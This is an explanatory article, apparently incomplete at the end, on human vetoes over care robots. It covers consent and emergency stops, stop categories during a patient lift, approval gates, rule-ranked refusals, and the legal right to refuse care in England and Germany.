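# The human veto in service robots: how it works, why it is demanded and what the law guarantees

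## What a human veto over a service robot is

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as lifting a patient, fetching a drink or reminding someone to take medicine. A human veto is a person's power to keep the robot out of the room, forbid it to decide certain things by itself, or stop it while it moves. The idea entered the debate on care robots in 2001, when researchers in Germany recommended that people in treatment and care be able to withhold approval from a robot's own decisions. Engineers and lawmakers have made a related demand for a way to stop a machine while it acts.

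The term service robot also covers milking machines and robot vacuum cleaners, but the argument about vetoes is mostly about care. Industrial robots traditionally work behind a safety fence, and trained people run them. A care robot works within arm's reach of people who have no such training, may be ill or frail, and often did not choose the robot. The care recipient is the person the robot helps, at home, in a care home or in hospital.

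### What care robots decide by themselves

Many of the robots now used in care do fairly modest things. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled Stretch 4 robot that rolls into a couple's living room in Durham, New Hampshire, several times a day. It asks Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia, whether he wants to exercise now, and tells him to answer yes or no. It also reminds him of meals and medicines, and prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. The usual version of the Stretch 4 also has a gripper that can pick up a water bottle and hold it out for a person to drink through a straw.

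The robot decides very little of this itself. People wrote the care protocol, and a copy hangs on the couple's wall. Without human input, the software only works out where the robot is and who is in the room, using cameras and household sensors. An error there could mean a reminder comes at the wrong moment or not at all. Brenda Marquis's husband could be alone with the robot when that happens, because she now leaves him with it while she buys groceries.

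A wheeled humanoid at a nursing home in Shenzhen delivers supplies, folds clothes and tidies tabletops in the residents' rooms, according to *How large is China’s companion robot market?*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. If nobody has told the robot where a resident's glasses belong, it also makes a decision when it puts them away.

Lifting a person is much harder. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's humanoid robot AIREC picked up a medical mannequin from a bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down without human intervention. Japanese robots moved people from bed to chair between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver did part of the work, such as lifting the legs. AIREC's mannequin weighed 15 kg. To hold a 50 kg person, each of the robot's shoulder motors would need about 375 newton-metres of torque, but the current ones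 are rated at 220. The robot also replayed movements from a simulation, so it could not adapt to what happened during the lift, and some of the replays failed.

The team trained a policy in simulation, a program that learns by trial and error which movements earn a reward. They gave it some guidance, such as which parts of the robot should stay close to which parts of the patient's body, and left the other decisions to training. In most training runs for the shorter transfer, the robot's right hand ended up around the patient's upper left calf, and in one run around the left thigh. Without the guidance, policies typically threw or dropped the simulated patient or lifted it by a single thigh or the head, and one carried it upside down by the ankles.

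Here, "decides" means only that software selects one action among several without a person confirming the selection first. The selection can happen on the spot, as with the bathroom prompt, or earlier, in training, as with AIREC's grip.

### The control hierarchy

A robot's control hierarchy ranks the people and the parts of the software that can command it, and so determines which command prevails when two conflict. In AIREC's design, the learned policy issues small changes of joint position thirty times a second, and a simpler controller turns them into movement. On the real robot, a stability monitor overrides both, but only to halt execution when the balance point leaves the area that supports the machine.

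People also have places in the hierarchy. A manager may schedule the morning transfers and a care worker may start each one, within speed limits set by the manufacturer. The resident may want to stay in bed. Giving her a veto means ranking her refusal above the commands it contradicts. A veto is only a power to block, so it lets her prevent the lift but does not entitle her to have the robot carry her into the garden instead.

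### The recommendation of 2001

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely consequences, done to advise the people who decide about it. In the 1970s and 1980s, its practitioners dealt with robots mainly as a matter of factory work, costs and jobs. They returned to the subject with the German book *Robotik* (2001), by Christaller, Decker and six colleagues, which ends with 16 recommendations for action. Some of these deal with liability for damage, and under another, robots in care are acceptable only as tools or technical assistants.

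The relevant recommendation concerns the position of humans in the control hierarchy. Michael Decker, who co-wrote it, gave an English version in 2012. It opens with the principle that people must keep their competence to determine their own aims when robots are involved, and with a ban on treating people as instruments, which goes back to Kant. Robots must be controllable, meaning transparent, predictable and responsive. People must be told of all the cases in which a robot has its own sphere of decision, and they must give their "explicit or implicit approval". A refusal "should have a veto function, especially for medical treatment and care". Decker had already discussed this veto function in a 2008 article on caregiving robots.

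The proposed norm was not binding, and it leaves much open. If approval can be implicit, a care home resident who hears the explanation and raises no objection may count as having agreed, even though residents have many reasons to keep quiet in front of the staff they depend on. Critics have also objected that the veto presumes a cognitively fit patient.

The duty to inform deserves as much attention as the veto, because people cannot refuse a decision they don't know the robot is making. This duty is harder to fulfil when the robot learns how to move through training. Miller and colleagues chose roughly which parts of the robot should stay near which parts of the patient, but the exact hold differed from one training run to the next. A care home using such a robot would have to explain the hold to its residents even though nobody had fully designed it.

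### Presence, delegated decisions and actions under way

In his 2012 article, Decker also summarised the recommendation in his own words, writing that no care recipient should be "forced to accept the presence of a robot in his care environment". This describes a veto over the robot's presence, whereas the recommendation itself is about the decisions that people delegate to a robot. Engineers who talk of overriding a robot usually mean a third kind of veto, over an action already under way.

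A robot's presence can be a problem before it has done anything. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, includes the case of relatives who force a service robot into the home of a patient with capacity, meaning the legal and practical ability to understand and make one's own decisions. A resident in Shenzhen who disliked the tidying robot would need a way to refuse it entry to her home.

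Someone else may welcome the robot and still want to keep certain decisions. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), researchers asked several groups, including residents and relatives, about a robot that reminds a resident of a therapy session which she then refuses to attend. All the groups agreed that her autonomy should take priority over the value of care. All except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before it accepted the refusal; one relative said that it "should motivate but not decide". A veto that takes effect only after friendly persuasion is weaker than one that takes effect at once, and the residents, who would be the ones persuaded, did not ask for the persuasion. They also wanted a say in the robot's duties, for example whether it should only remind them of therapy or also accompany them to the room and back.

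*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, calls for simple ways to pause, reset, modify or override what a robot does throughout the interaction. It also argues that consent at the outset does little to keep people aware of when a robot is recording, and so recommends signals at the moment it happens. Initial consent seems similarly limited for physical help, since a resident who agreed on Monday to let a robot lift her may want it to stop on Thursday if her arm is trapped.

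A *consent veto* is a refusal, in advance or at any later time, to have a robot present or to let it decide certain things by itself. An *operational override* stops, reverses or replaces a robot's action while it is under way. The *veto holder* is the person entitled to use either of them. When the robot in Durham asks Brian Marquis for a yes or no before the exercises, he can use a consent veto by saying no. If he wanted to stop the exercises halfway through, he would need an operational override.

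A consent veto depends on information and on other people respecting the answer, and it can often wait an hour. An operational override depends on a button, a voice command or a nearby colleague, and it may have to work within a second or two. A care home can provide one and neglect the other. It may put a robot with an excellent stop button in the room of a man who never wanted it there, or respect a resident's wishes on the day she moves in but give her no way to stop the machine that is holding her.

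### A resident says "stop"

This case is invented, and no robot can yet do all of it reliably. Some weeks ago, staff at a care home told a woman living there about a robot that moves residents from bed to wheelchair, and she agreed to use it. This morning a care worker starts the transfer and then turns to the resident in the next bed. The robot slides its arms under the woman's back and thighs, lifts her and begins to turn towards the wheelchair. Halfway there, with only the robot's arms beneath her, she says "stop".

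By telling the robot to stop, she has called for an operational override. She may also be withdrawing the consent she gave, for today or permanently. Or perhaps her shoulder hurts, and she wants the robot to adjust its hold and then move her to the wheelchair. Obeying her literally would be a poor response in any of these cases, because a robot that freezes leaves her hanging in the air. Engineers look for a *safe state*, a condition in which the robot can remain without endangering anyone. When the robot is holding a person, standing still is not always safe. It could lower her onto the bed or into the chair, whichever is closer, but it would then keep moving her after she had told it to stop.

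It is also uncertain whether the robot would register what she says. The inputs that Miller and colleagues list for AIREC's policy include joint positions, torques, balance, and the distances between robot and body, but not speech. She might struggle instead. To imitate sudden movements such as spasms, Miller and colleagues trained a version of the policy while applying random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated patient's chest. This version learned to hold the patient closer and more tightly. That is a sensible response to a spasm but the opposite of what a woman trying to get free wants, and a policy that receives only positions and forces may have no way to tell the two apart.

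One technical question is how her refusal can override the program that is lifting her. Another is whether the care worker, whose back is turned, could act in time. It is also unclear what should happen if the resident has dementia or her daughter insists that the transfer go ahead, and who is responsible if the stop itself causes a fall. The last question is whether the law requires the manufacturer to build in a way of stopping.

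Those who follow the 2001 recommendation would give the care recipient the last word, because the robot is acting on her body and in her life. Others would share the veto among her, the staff and sometimes the family, partly because they doubt that every recipient has the capacity to decide. Participants in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), for example, worried about informed consent from psychiatric patients. Some defend the override because it keeps a human responsible for what the machine does, but critics reply that it merely supplies someone to blame. Still others would limit the veto and let robots refuse or question some orders. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate, and one of its possible replies is to decline and offer to bring a dolly. The review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly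 Care* quotes Amanda and Noel Sharkey's 2012 warning that letting care robots restrain people to avoid harm could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

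## How a veto is built into a robot's control system

When the resident says "stop" while a robot is lifting them, the control system has to detect the command and override whatever is moving the robot's arms. Robot makers usually divide the control system into layers. A task planner works out what the robot should do, a behaviour manager selects its current action, and a motion controller turns that action into joint movements. A separate safety circuit can halt the motors regardless of what the other layers command. The names and boundaries of the layers vary between robots.

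A person can intervene at each layer. The upper layers can carry out a detailed instruction such as "put me back on the bed", but only if a lot of software works correctly. The safety circuit is far more dependable, but it can do little except stop the robot.

### From the task plan to the motors

The planner receives a goal, such as having the woman in her wheelchair by eight o'clock, and breaks it into steps: approach the bed, slide the arms under her, lift, turn, lower. People intervene here by changing the goal or ruling out certain steps. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes a control system in which the planner can only propose a step. Each of the robot's skills has a machine-readable description that lists the permissions it requires, its risk level, the conditions that must hold beforehand and how the robot can undo it. A supervising layer, separate from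 the planner, compares each proposal with this description and with the rules for the place where the robot is working. It can allow the step, refuse it, pass it to a human or change it, for example by reducing the force and speed of a grasp when people share the room.

A consent veto fits naturally here. If the woman refuses to let the robot lift her at all, staff could withdraw its permission to lift her. The supervising layer would then reject every such lift, including one that a manager had scheduled, and she would not have to refuse again each morning. But withdrawing permission only blocks lifts that have not started, so she would still need a way to stop one in progress.

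The behaviour manager can drop one task in favour of another, so a request to "put me down" enters at this layer. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a system for a rehabilitation robot in which tasks required by a set of ethical rules override those the behaviour manager had planned. Before the robot changes its behaviour, it must reach a quiescent state, a stable configuration from which the change is safe. A robot reminding someone to eat is probably in such a state most of the time, but one with a person in its arms may need several seconds to reach it, which delays even a command that takes priority over the lift.

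The motion controller in a robot arm typically corrects the joints every 1 to 10 milliseconds, according to Qin and colleagues. A care worker can intervene at this level by taking direct control of the arms, perhaps with a joystick, or by lowering the limits on speed and force. Taking control overrules the robot's chosen path, whereas lowering the limits only slows the robot down. Either way, the care worker needs some training and a clear view of the woman's arms and legs.

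Emergency stop buttons and some sensors bypass all of this. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a copy of a safety manual from the robot maker ABB, describes dedicated safety inputs on the controller for these devices. Someone who presses the button overrules the planner, the behaviour manager, the motion controller and any other person who wants the robot to continue. But the button only sends a stop command, so the robot won't lower the woman first unless the manufacturer has built that into the stop.

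### Why the stop function needs its own circuit

If the stop command travels only through the planner, one fault can disable both the planner and the stop. People may need to stop the robot precisely because the planner has misjudged the situation, has crashed or is waiting for a network connection. A spoken command also depends on speech recognition, which may fail if the user is frightened or a television is on.

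Learned models add another difficulty. The policy that moves the lifting robot AIREC, for example, responded to simulated spasms by holding the patient more tightly. Designers could give such a policy the stop command as another input, but they would have to test how reliably it followed the command, and they could not test every position a patient might be in. A circuit that disables the motors does not depend on the policy's response.

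A separate circuit is also much easier to test, and the results still hold when the manufacturer updates the planner. The testing company TÜV Rheinland certified the safety functions of robot arms from Universal Robots to performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades for safety controls. Nobody can currently give a comparable grade to a language model that plans a robot's tasks.

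Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their supervising layer has limits. For the fastest reactions, such as reflexive collision avoidance, they recommend safeguards in the controller or the hardware, because another software layer could cause too much delay. Their layer also doesn't suit learned policies that turn camera images directly into movement, since these have no separate steps to approve. Supervision would then have to limit the robot's speed or the space its arms may enter. A policy that performs an entire transfer as one continuous movement may also lack a separate skill for lowering the patient, which somebody would then have to build.

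A robot can still accept a spoken veto. Speech may be the only practical way for a woman whose arms are pinned to object, and the planner may be the only layer that can interpret "not so fast, my shoulder hurts". But at least one way of stopping the robot should work even when speech recognition, the planner and the learned policy have all failed.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

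A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A protective stop usually comes from a safeguard, such as a sensor that detects someone in the robot's path. The ABB manual treats the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" that must not replace other safeguards. The button only helps if somebody notices the danger and can reach it. Microsoft's workplace rules, *Robot Safety Basics*, require both kinds of stop on every robot system, and the emergency stop must be independent.

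Protective stops are harder to design for care robots. A factory robot can stop whenever somebody comes close, but a robot that lifts people has to touch them. It must distinguish necessary contact from contact that hurts, probably by measuring force and position, and the right limits may differ from one frail person to another.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The table below draws on Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and *Glossary*, and its last column applies only to that company's robot arms.

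| Category | What the robot does | When Universal Robots uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as possible, and the arm may leave its path. | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | Slows down under control along its path, comes to a standstill and then loses power. | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Slows down under control, comes to a standstill and keeps its power. | Protective stop |

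An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to *Stop category*, a page by the robot maker Rainbow Robotics. The sensor maker wenglor is stricter and rules out category 2 for any shutdown in the event of danger, although Universal Robots uses category 2 for protective stops. Product law and standards determine which stops a manufacturer must fit. The categories describe only the motors and their power, not what happens to a person the robot is holding.

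### Stopping in the middle of a lift

Suppose the care worker hears the woman, turns round and presses a button that triggers a category 0 stop. This cuts power to the motors, so they no longer hold her up. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* says that in a category 0 stop the drive coasts to a standstill, provided that no external force works against it. The woman's weight is such a force, about 490 newtons if she weighs 50 kg. If the arms have no brakes, she sinks or falls. If they have brakes, the arms lock abruptly and may jolt her. She then stays suspended, and the robot cannot lower her or release a trapped shoulder until someone restores the power.

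A category 1 stop is gentler because the robot slows down before the brakes take over. But if it does nothing more, the woman is still in the air with the power off. *Stop Category*, by wenglor, defines the stop so that the power goes off after a delay, once the machine is in a safe state. The robot could use that delay to lower her.

Heavy industry already does something similar. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of cold mills, which hold metal sheet under high tension. A controlled stop reduces the tension gradually, whereas a sudden loss of power would leave the sheet taut and liable to break. A robot holding a person should likewise lower them gradually before it loses power. At 10 centimetres a second, it would need four seconds to lower the woman 40 centimetres onto her bed, and if its grip was hurting her, the pain might continue until then.

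In a category 2 stop, the robot holds the woman where she is and keeps its power, so it can lower her or adjust its grip as soon as somebody tells it to. This is probably the best of the three stops for a short pause, but it relies on the battery, motors and controller continuing to work. Rainbow Robotics also describes a safeguard in which the stationary robot monitors its position and starts a category 0 stop if it detects a change. This makes sense for a factory arm, because an arm that moves when it should be still may well be faulty. But if a lifting robot has the same safeguard, the woman could shift its arms by struggling and so cut the power while she is in the air.

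Sometimes the power should still go off at once. Control Design puts a fire in category 0. The same might apply if a faulty motor keeps pressing on the woman's ribs, because a controlled descent would rely on the failed motor. The best way to stop therefore depends on how far the lift has got and what has gone wrong, so a single button that triggers a single stop category cannot cover every case.

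When a robot lifts a person from a bed into a wheelchair, its designers have to define a safe state for every stage of the lift. While the mattress still carries the person's weight, the robot can stop, relax its arms and withdraw them slowly. Once the person is in the air, the robot should lower them onto the bed or into the wheelchair, whichever it can reach sooner. If the wheelchair has rolled away and someone else is standing beside the bed, the robot may have to keep holding the person and call for help.

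When staff ask for the woman's consent, they could explain that "stop" in mid-air means "put me down on the nearest safe surface". This would largely resolve the conflict between obeying her and continuing to move her, because she would have agreed in advance to the movement that follows her veto.

A general-purpose undo command would not be enough. In Qin and colleagues' example of a skill description, the robot undoes the grasping of an object by releasing it and pulling back its arm. That may be fine for a cup on a table, but a robot that did this while lifting the woman would drop her. Undoing an action also worked only 53.3% of the time in their simulation, because some skills could not be undone and the researchers had programmed the rest to fail occasionally.

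The same problem arises when the supervising software itself breaks down. Qin and colleagues' system then halts all actions by default, which they admit could cause other failures when time matters. Halting is much safer when a robot is about to pick something up than when it is already holding a person. They cite an older design, the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler and more thoroughly checked controller can take over from a more capable one. In the lifting example, a learned policy could do the lifting, and a simple, separately tested routine could take over to lower the woman if needed. That routine would need its own power supply and sensors to keep working through faults that disable the rest of the robot.

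### Approval before action

An approval gate makes the robot wait for a person's permission before it acts. Qin and colleagues' design lets an operator require approval before every action, or only when the software refers a risky one to a human. People can also have the right to interrupt the robot at any moment or take over its controls. In the weakest setting, they only review the action afterwards, which helps show what went wrong but is not a veto.

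Approval is a kind of consent veto that applies to one action at a time. It suits a lift because a lift is risky and hard to reverse, and a few seconds' wait does little harm. It would mostly be a nuisance for a lunch reminder. But the woman can only approve what she can foresee, so she also needs the right to interrupt.

In 2026, Qin and colleagues tested such a gate in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. The robot requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space it shared with people, sometimes without human approval. The system blocked all of the unapproved requests when the gate was in place and none when it was not.

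However, Qin and colleagues state that no person took part and that a random number generator supplied the approvals. The test therefore showed that the software obeys an approval signal, which is necessary but not very surprising, since it was written to do so. The test did not examine whether a tired care worker would notice that the wheelchair's brakes were off, or whether a resident would understand what she was approving.

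Their other experiments show why a robot needs checks while it is moving as well as approval beforehand. They compared their system with two imitations of published designs that check actions only in advance. All three systems intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. When something went wrong during an action, such as excessive force, the two imitations detected nothing and carried on every time. The full system detected 61.3% of these violations and continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases.

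The direction of this result is more informative than the exact numbers. Qin and colleagues assigned the simulated monitor a probability of noticing a violation in each type of environment. These probabilities averaged 60%, so a detection rate of about 61% was to be expected. The monitor's lowest detection rate was 24.8%, for people who came too close, largely because it only checked for them in the setting designed for spaces shared with humans. A care robot would always use that setting and should do better, but the simulation gives no reliable estimate of how much better. The study also did not test a real robot.

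The veto also depends on whose approval opens the gate. In the lifting example, the care worker's command to start might open it even if nobody had asked the woman that morning. The gate would have to require both the care worker's command and the woman's agreement for her refusal to stop the lift.

### When the rules rank a refusal

A robot can also follow written rules about when to pause and whom to call. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps patients with diabetes through exercise and diet programmes. Each rule has a default instruction, usually followed by exceptions. One rule covers a patient who is not exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages him instead. If it has already done that, it asks him on its screen whether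 he wants to rest, stop or continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells him the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Anyone can read this explicit control hierarchy and object to it. The order of the exceptions matters because the software reaches the one for physical problems only after the robot has encouraged the patient, so a man whose knee starts to hurt may first hear that he should keep going. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and to distinguish a lack of motivation from a real physical problem. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming, outside these rules. That may be sensible, but it means the rules alone do not give the patient a dependable way to stop.

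Under another of their rules, the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired while exercising, unless he has said he prefers to exercise in silence. The designers thus chose persuasion, at least for tiredness, although the residents in the study of therapy reminders had not asked for it.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the system selected the response the rules required every time. The response reached the robot after about 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is fast enough for a conversation or an exercise session. They also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot called ARI.

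The tests gave the software the conditions directly, including whether the patient had a physical problem, so they showed that it applies its rules correctly, but not that a robot can recognise pain in someone's face or voice. The four experts who reviewed the rules were academics, mostly from computer science and related fields, who had published on this type of rule. Patients and nurses might have put the exceptions in a different order.

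Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, let the ranking vary from one care setting to another. Their simulated robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder, later acknowledges it, and still doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose, or report it to a care worker straight away. Its fixed rules forbid it to disobey the resident's instructions and require it to report a dose she hasn't taken after acknowledging the reminder.

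The robot may break a rule, or reject an action that the rules permit, if similar cases judged by an experienced care practitioner support doing so and the decision fits the robot's "character". This character consists of three adjustable settings: the weight given to the resident's autonomy, the weight given to her wellbeing, and the robot's risk tolerance. The robot gives priority to the resident's command only when choosing among actions that the ethical software has already allowed.

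The weight given to autonomy can determine whether the program blocks a report about a resident. The program scores each action's effect on her autonomy from 1, for obeying her, down to −1, for physically restraining her. Reporting her to a care worker scores −0.7. Suppose the practitioner's cases count against reporting her on the grounds of autonomy. The program then rejects reporting if its score is below (C − 10)/10, where C is the weight of autonomy, up to a maximum of 10. If C is 8, the limit is −0.2 and the robot does not report her. If C is 2, the limit is −0.8, so this check does not prevent the report.

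Ramanayake and Nallur compared four robots with different characters in six situations. All four alerted the care worker when missing the medicine could be fatal, as with insulin, but they differed when it mattered less. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, a robot that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk eventually just recorded the missed dose, a cautious robot that favoured autonomy kept reminding her, and one that favoured wellbeing contacted the care worker. For a medicine of medium importance, such as one for blood pressure, two of the robots eventually rated the resident's request to postpone the reminder as undesirable.

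Two ethicists gave most of these behaviours between 3 and 5 points out of 5, although one gave a 2 to a robot that kept repeating its reminder. They judged each robot in light of its character, so their ratings are little help in deciding which character a resident should get. Ramanayake and Nallur expect care facilities to choose the settings, so a manager could make a resident's refusal count for less by changing a number the resident never sees. They also describe the simulation as deliberately simplified and not intended for real-world use.

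Both systems make the ranking visible, which is an advantage over a learned policy, where nobody can find it. They also let the robot set aside some of what a person wants, which is close to letting it decline an order. Residents of a care home that uses such a system should at least be able to find out which of their commands the robot may set aside and who decided that.

### What a working veto needs

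For the robot in the lifting example, a specification might read as follows.

- The resident can reach the veto from every position in which the robot may hold her, including with both arms pinned. If she cannot speak or press a button, she has another signal, such as an eye movement.
- She and the robot understand the signal in the same way. The robot confirms it aloud, and if it cannot tell "stop" from "adjust your grip", it treats the signal as "stop".
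- Her veto has priority over the schedule, the planner and the care worker's command to continue. Only the movement needed to reach the safe state may come first, and staff have explained that movement to her beforehand.
- At least one way of stopping is independent of the planner, the network, speech recognition and the learned policy.
- The design is fail-safe. If power or communication fails, brakes hold her weight, and staff have a way to lower her by hand.
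- The robot logs who used the veto, when, what it was doing and how long it took to reach the safe state. It also logs any veto that it set aside, and by which rule.
- Releasing the stop button does not restart the lift. Omron's *Techman Robot Safety Manual* requires the user to confirm that no hazard remains before releasing the button by hand. In care, that check is only half of what is needed. A care worker can confirm that the robot is safe to use again, but if the woman stopped it because she no longer wanted the lift, it stays off until she, or someone entitled to decide for her, agrees to continue.

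## The case for giving the person cared for the last word

Some writers on care robots hold that a care recipient who has the mental capacity to decide should have the last word on whether a robot touches her, watches her or makes decisions that affect her. In their view, relatives, staff and managers may argue with her, but they may not overrule her refusal, and she does not owe them a reason. The case rests partly on Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and partly on a comparison with patients, who may refuse medical treatment.

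### From Kant's formula to a veto

Under Kant's formula of humanity (1785), people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Decker's *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection* (2008) starts from this formula to judge the use of robots in caring for old or ill people. The English version it quotes leaves out "merely", but Kant's German includes the word, and the argument depends on it. A resident who has a care worker wash her back uses him as a means, which is acceptable because he took the job knowing what it involved and can resign.

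In Kant's view, people have this special standing because they can set their own aims. Robots can't do this, and Decker describes them as primarily a means to an end, replacing human actions or parts of them. The aim behind a robot's decision therefore comes from a person, such as a manager who wants everyone dressed by eight or an engineer who chose which movements earned a reward in training. If the resident had no chance to accept or reject that aim, the robot is moving her body for someone else's purposes.

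Her approval changes this, because she then adopts the aim or at least agrees to go along with it, but only if she could have said no. If the robot will lift her whatever she answers, asking her is mere politeness. She therefore needs a veto, meaning a refusal that binds both the staff and the software.

The claim that a robot acting without approval uses her *merely* as a means is easier to question. A robot that turns a sleeping patient to prevent bedsores serves her interests, even if nobody asked her. Defenders of the veto can reply that the formula protects her as someone who decides, not only as someone with interests. On that reading, forcing help on her is wrong even when the help does her good.

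*Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) reports a caregiver's account of a robot that a company brought into a nursing home in Suzhou, China, to deal with residents' urination and defecation. The residents had to lie still in a specific position while it worked, and it rubbed against their skin. Presumably nobody meant to use them as a means, but they had to adapt to the machine. The staff eventually took the job back, which the caregiver attributed to the robot working badly, not to any resident refusing it.

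Kant's idea of autonomy fits this case slightly awkwardly. For him, autonomy meant obeying a moral law that one gives oneself, so he had little reason to protect a refusal that was only a preference. The 2001 book *Robotik* dealt with this by separating three levels of autonomy, which Decker presented again in the lecture *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern* (2017). Technical autonomy is a machine's freedom to control its actions within a certain space. Personal autonomy is people's ability to act on their own reasons, which need not be moral or even strictly reasonable. Ideal autonomy would mean acting only on the moral law.

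The veto makes most sense as a protection of personal autonomy. A woman who refuses the robot because she can't stand its voice has used her veto properly. Understanding the veto this way makes the case for it more plausible but less purely Kantian, since Kant's formula of humanity does not by itself explain why disliking a voice should override a good care plan.

### Robots only as assistants

*Robotik* also recommends that care providers use robots only as tools or technical assistants, including to help people stay self-reliant at home. It argues that only humans should be responsible for caring for other humans, and that replacing someone's human carers with robots treats that person as an object. Its examples range from computer-aided ventilators and devices for moving patients between beds to assistants for people living at home.

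This recommendation partly conflicts with the veto, which leaves the choice to the resident. A ban on replacing carers applies even if she would choose the robot, and some people would surely rather have a robot than a stranger help them on the toilet. Replacing humans is not always degrading either. *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of camel races in the United Arab Emirates and other countries, where robots replaced child jockeys. A United Nations committee on children's rights welcomed the change.

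The recommendation is easier to defend if it applies to a person's care as a whole. A robot could then take over a task, perhaps at the resident's own request, as long as she still had people looking after her. The recommendation would also support the veto in practice, because a home that keeps its care workers has someone to send when a resident refuses the robot.

### The right to make one's own mistakes

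Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, reach much the same last-word view without relying on Kant, by comparing older people with other adults. They rank the user's autonomy above her safety and social contacts. Both authors took part in ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted the Care-O-bot, a robot that can fetch things and give reminders, as a companion for older people living alone.

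Sorell and Draper start with a middle-aged man whose daughter cooks his meals and does his laundry. She may dislike his friends, but she does not get to choose them. The same should hold for an older person, they argue, unless that person's ability to decide is impaired. Stiff joints and ordinary forgetfulness do not count as such an impairment, since many younger people have these problems and still run their own lives. An older person who can still decide is entitled to make mistakes and bear the consequences.

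This changes design quite radically. Sorell and Draper would let a capable user decide what counts as an emergency, so nobody would have to come to the house after a fall if she thought she could cope. A sensor that detected she had not taken her tablets could alert her instead of a carer and leave the decision to her. For a capable user, that would rule out the reports that Ramanayake and Nallur's medicine robot could make to care workers.

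Sorell and Draper do limit the user's authority over the robot. In 2010, Amanda and Noel Sharkey asked what a lifting robot should do if its user told it to drop her from a high balcony. Sorell and Draper think designers should program it to refuse, even if she had made the decision competently, because the robot could not normally tell whether she had.

But the balcony case is about a command to act, while a veto only stops the robot from acting. A harder case is a woman who refuses to let a robot carry her out of a burning room. To be consistent, defenders of the last word would have to accept her refusal if they knew she had mental capacity. In practice nobody would have time to find out, and the uncertainty that Sorell and Draper point to would favour carrying her out first.

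### The right to refuse treatment

The law already gives patients something close to the last word. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions, and an unwise decision alone does not prove otherwise. In 2002, the High Court held that a hospital had unlawfully continued to ventilate Ms B, a paralysed woman with capacity who wanted the ventilator switched off and knew she would die without it. The case is relevant to robots because *Robotik* includes computer-aided ventilators among its examples.

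Under section 630d of the German Civil Code, anyone providing medical treatment must first obtain the patient's consent. The patient can withdraw it at any time, without giving reasons or following any formal procedure. If this rule were applied to a robot, it would cover both a refusal in advance and a "stop" in the middle of a lift.

German constitutional law also contains a version of Kant's ban. As Nagenborg and colleagues recount, in 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down an aircraft. The court objected that the state would be turning the innocent people on board into objects by using their deaths to save others. That ruling concerned killing by the state, so it offers limited guidance on a private care home that uses a robot to wash people. Nagenborg and colleagues point out that fundamental rights mainly restrain public authorities,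 and that lawyers find it very hard to say how far the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds anyone else.

### From the hospital to the care home

Washing and lifting are usually personal care, not medical treatment, and a resident receives them under a contract with the home. In England she has much the same right to refuse care as treatment. Regulation 11 of the 2014 rules for care providers requires consent for both, and touching someone against her will can be unlawful in itself. The German rule on treatment is narrower, and a separate statute governs contracts that combine housing with care, but general law still protects the resident's body. Even if her contract mentions robots, it does not entitle staff to have one lift her by force, although refusing might affect her fees or even her place in the home.

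It is less clear whether a resident who agrees to a wash has also agreed to have a robot do it. The home could argue that she is paying for help with washing and that it can choose the equipment, as it does with a hoist. But a care worker controls a hoist throughout, while a robot may choose its own grip. That difference is probably reason enough for staff to ask her separately about the robot.

The medical rule applies less directly to monitoring because the robot need not touch anyone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets care providers process health data without consent when necessary for care, under certain safeguards. A resident who objects to a robot with a camera may therefore have a weaker legal position than one who refuses a lift. Sorell and Draper would give her more protection, at least in her own home. They think carers should introduce monitoring there only with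 the consent of a capable occupant, because she gives up some privacy in return for help.

The right to refuse also gives her no general right to an alternative. In the *Burke* case of 2005, the English Court of Appeal held that patients cannot demand a particular treatment. Germany's long-term care insurance code goes slightly further. Under Section 2, carers should meet people's reasonable wishes about how they receive help, within the scope of the benefits. A resident could cite this to ask for a human, but an insurer could reply that a second care worker at every transfer is outside that scope.

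None of these rules mentions robots, so applying them to robots requires argument. In its statement on care robots, the Austrian Bioethics Commission described the legal framework as very complex and deliberately left it out.

### Compulsory robots and opting out

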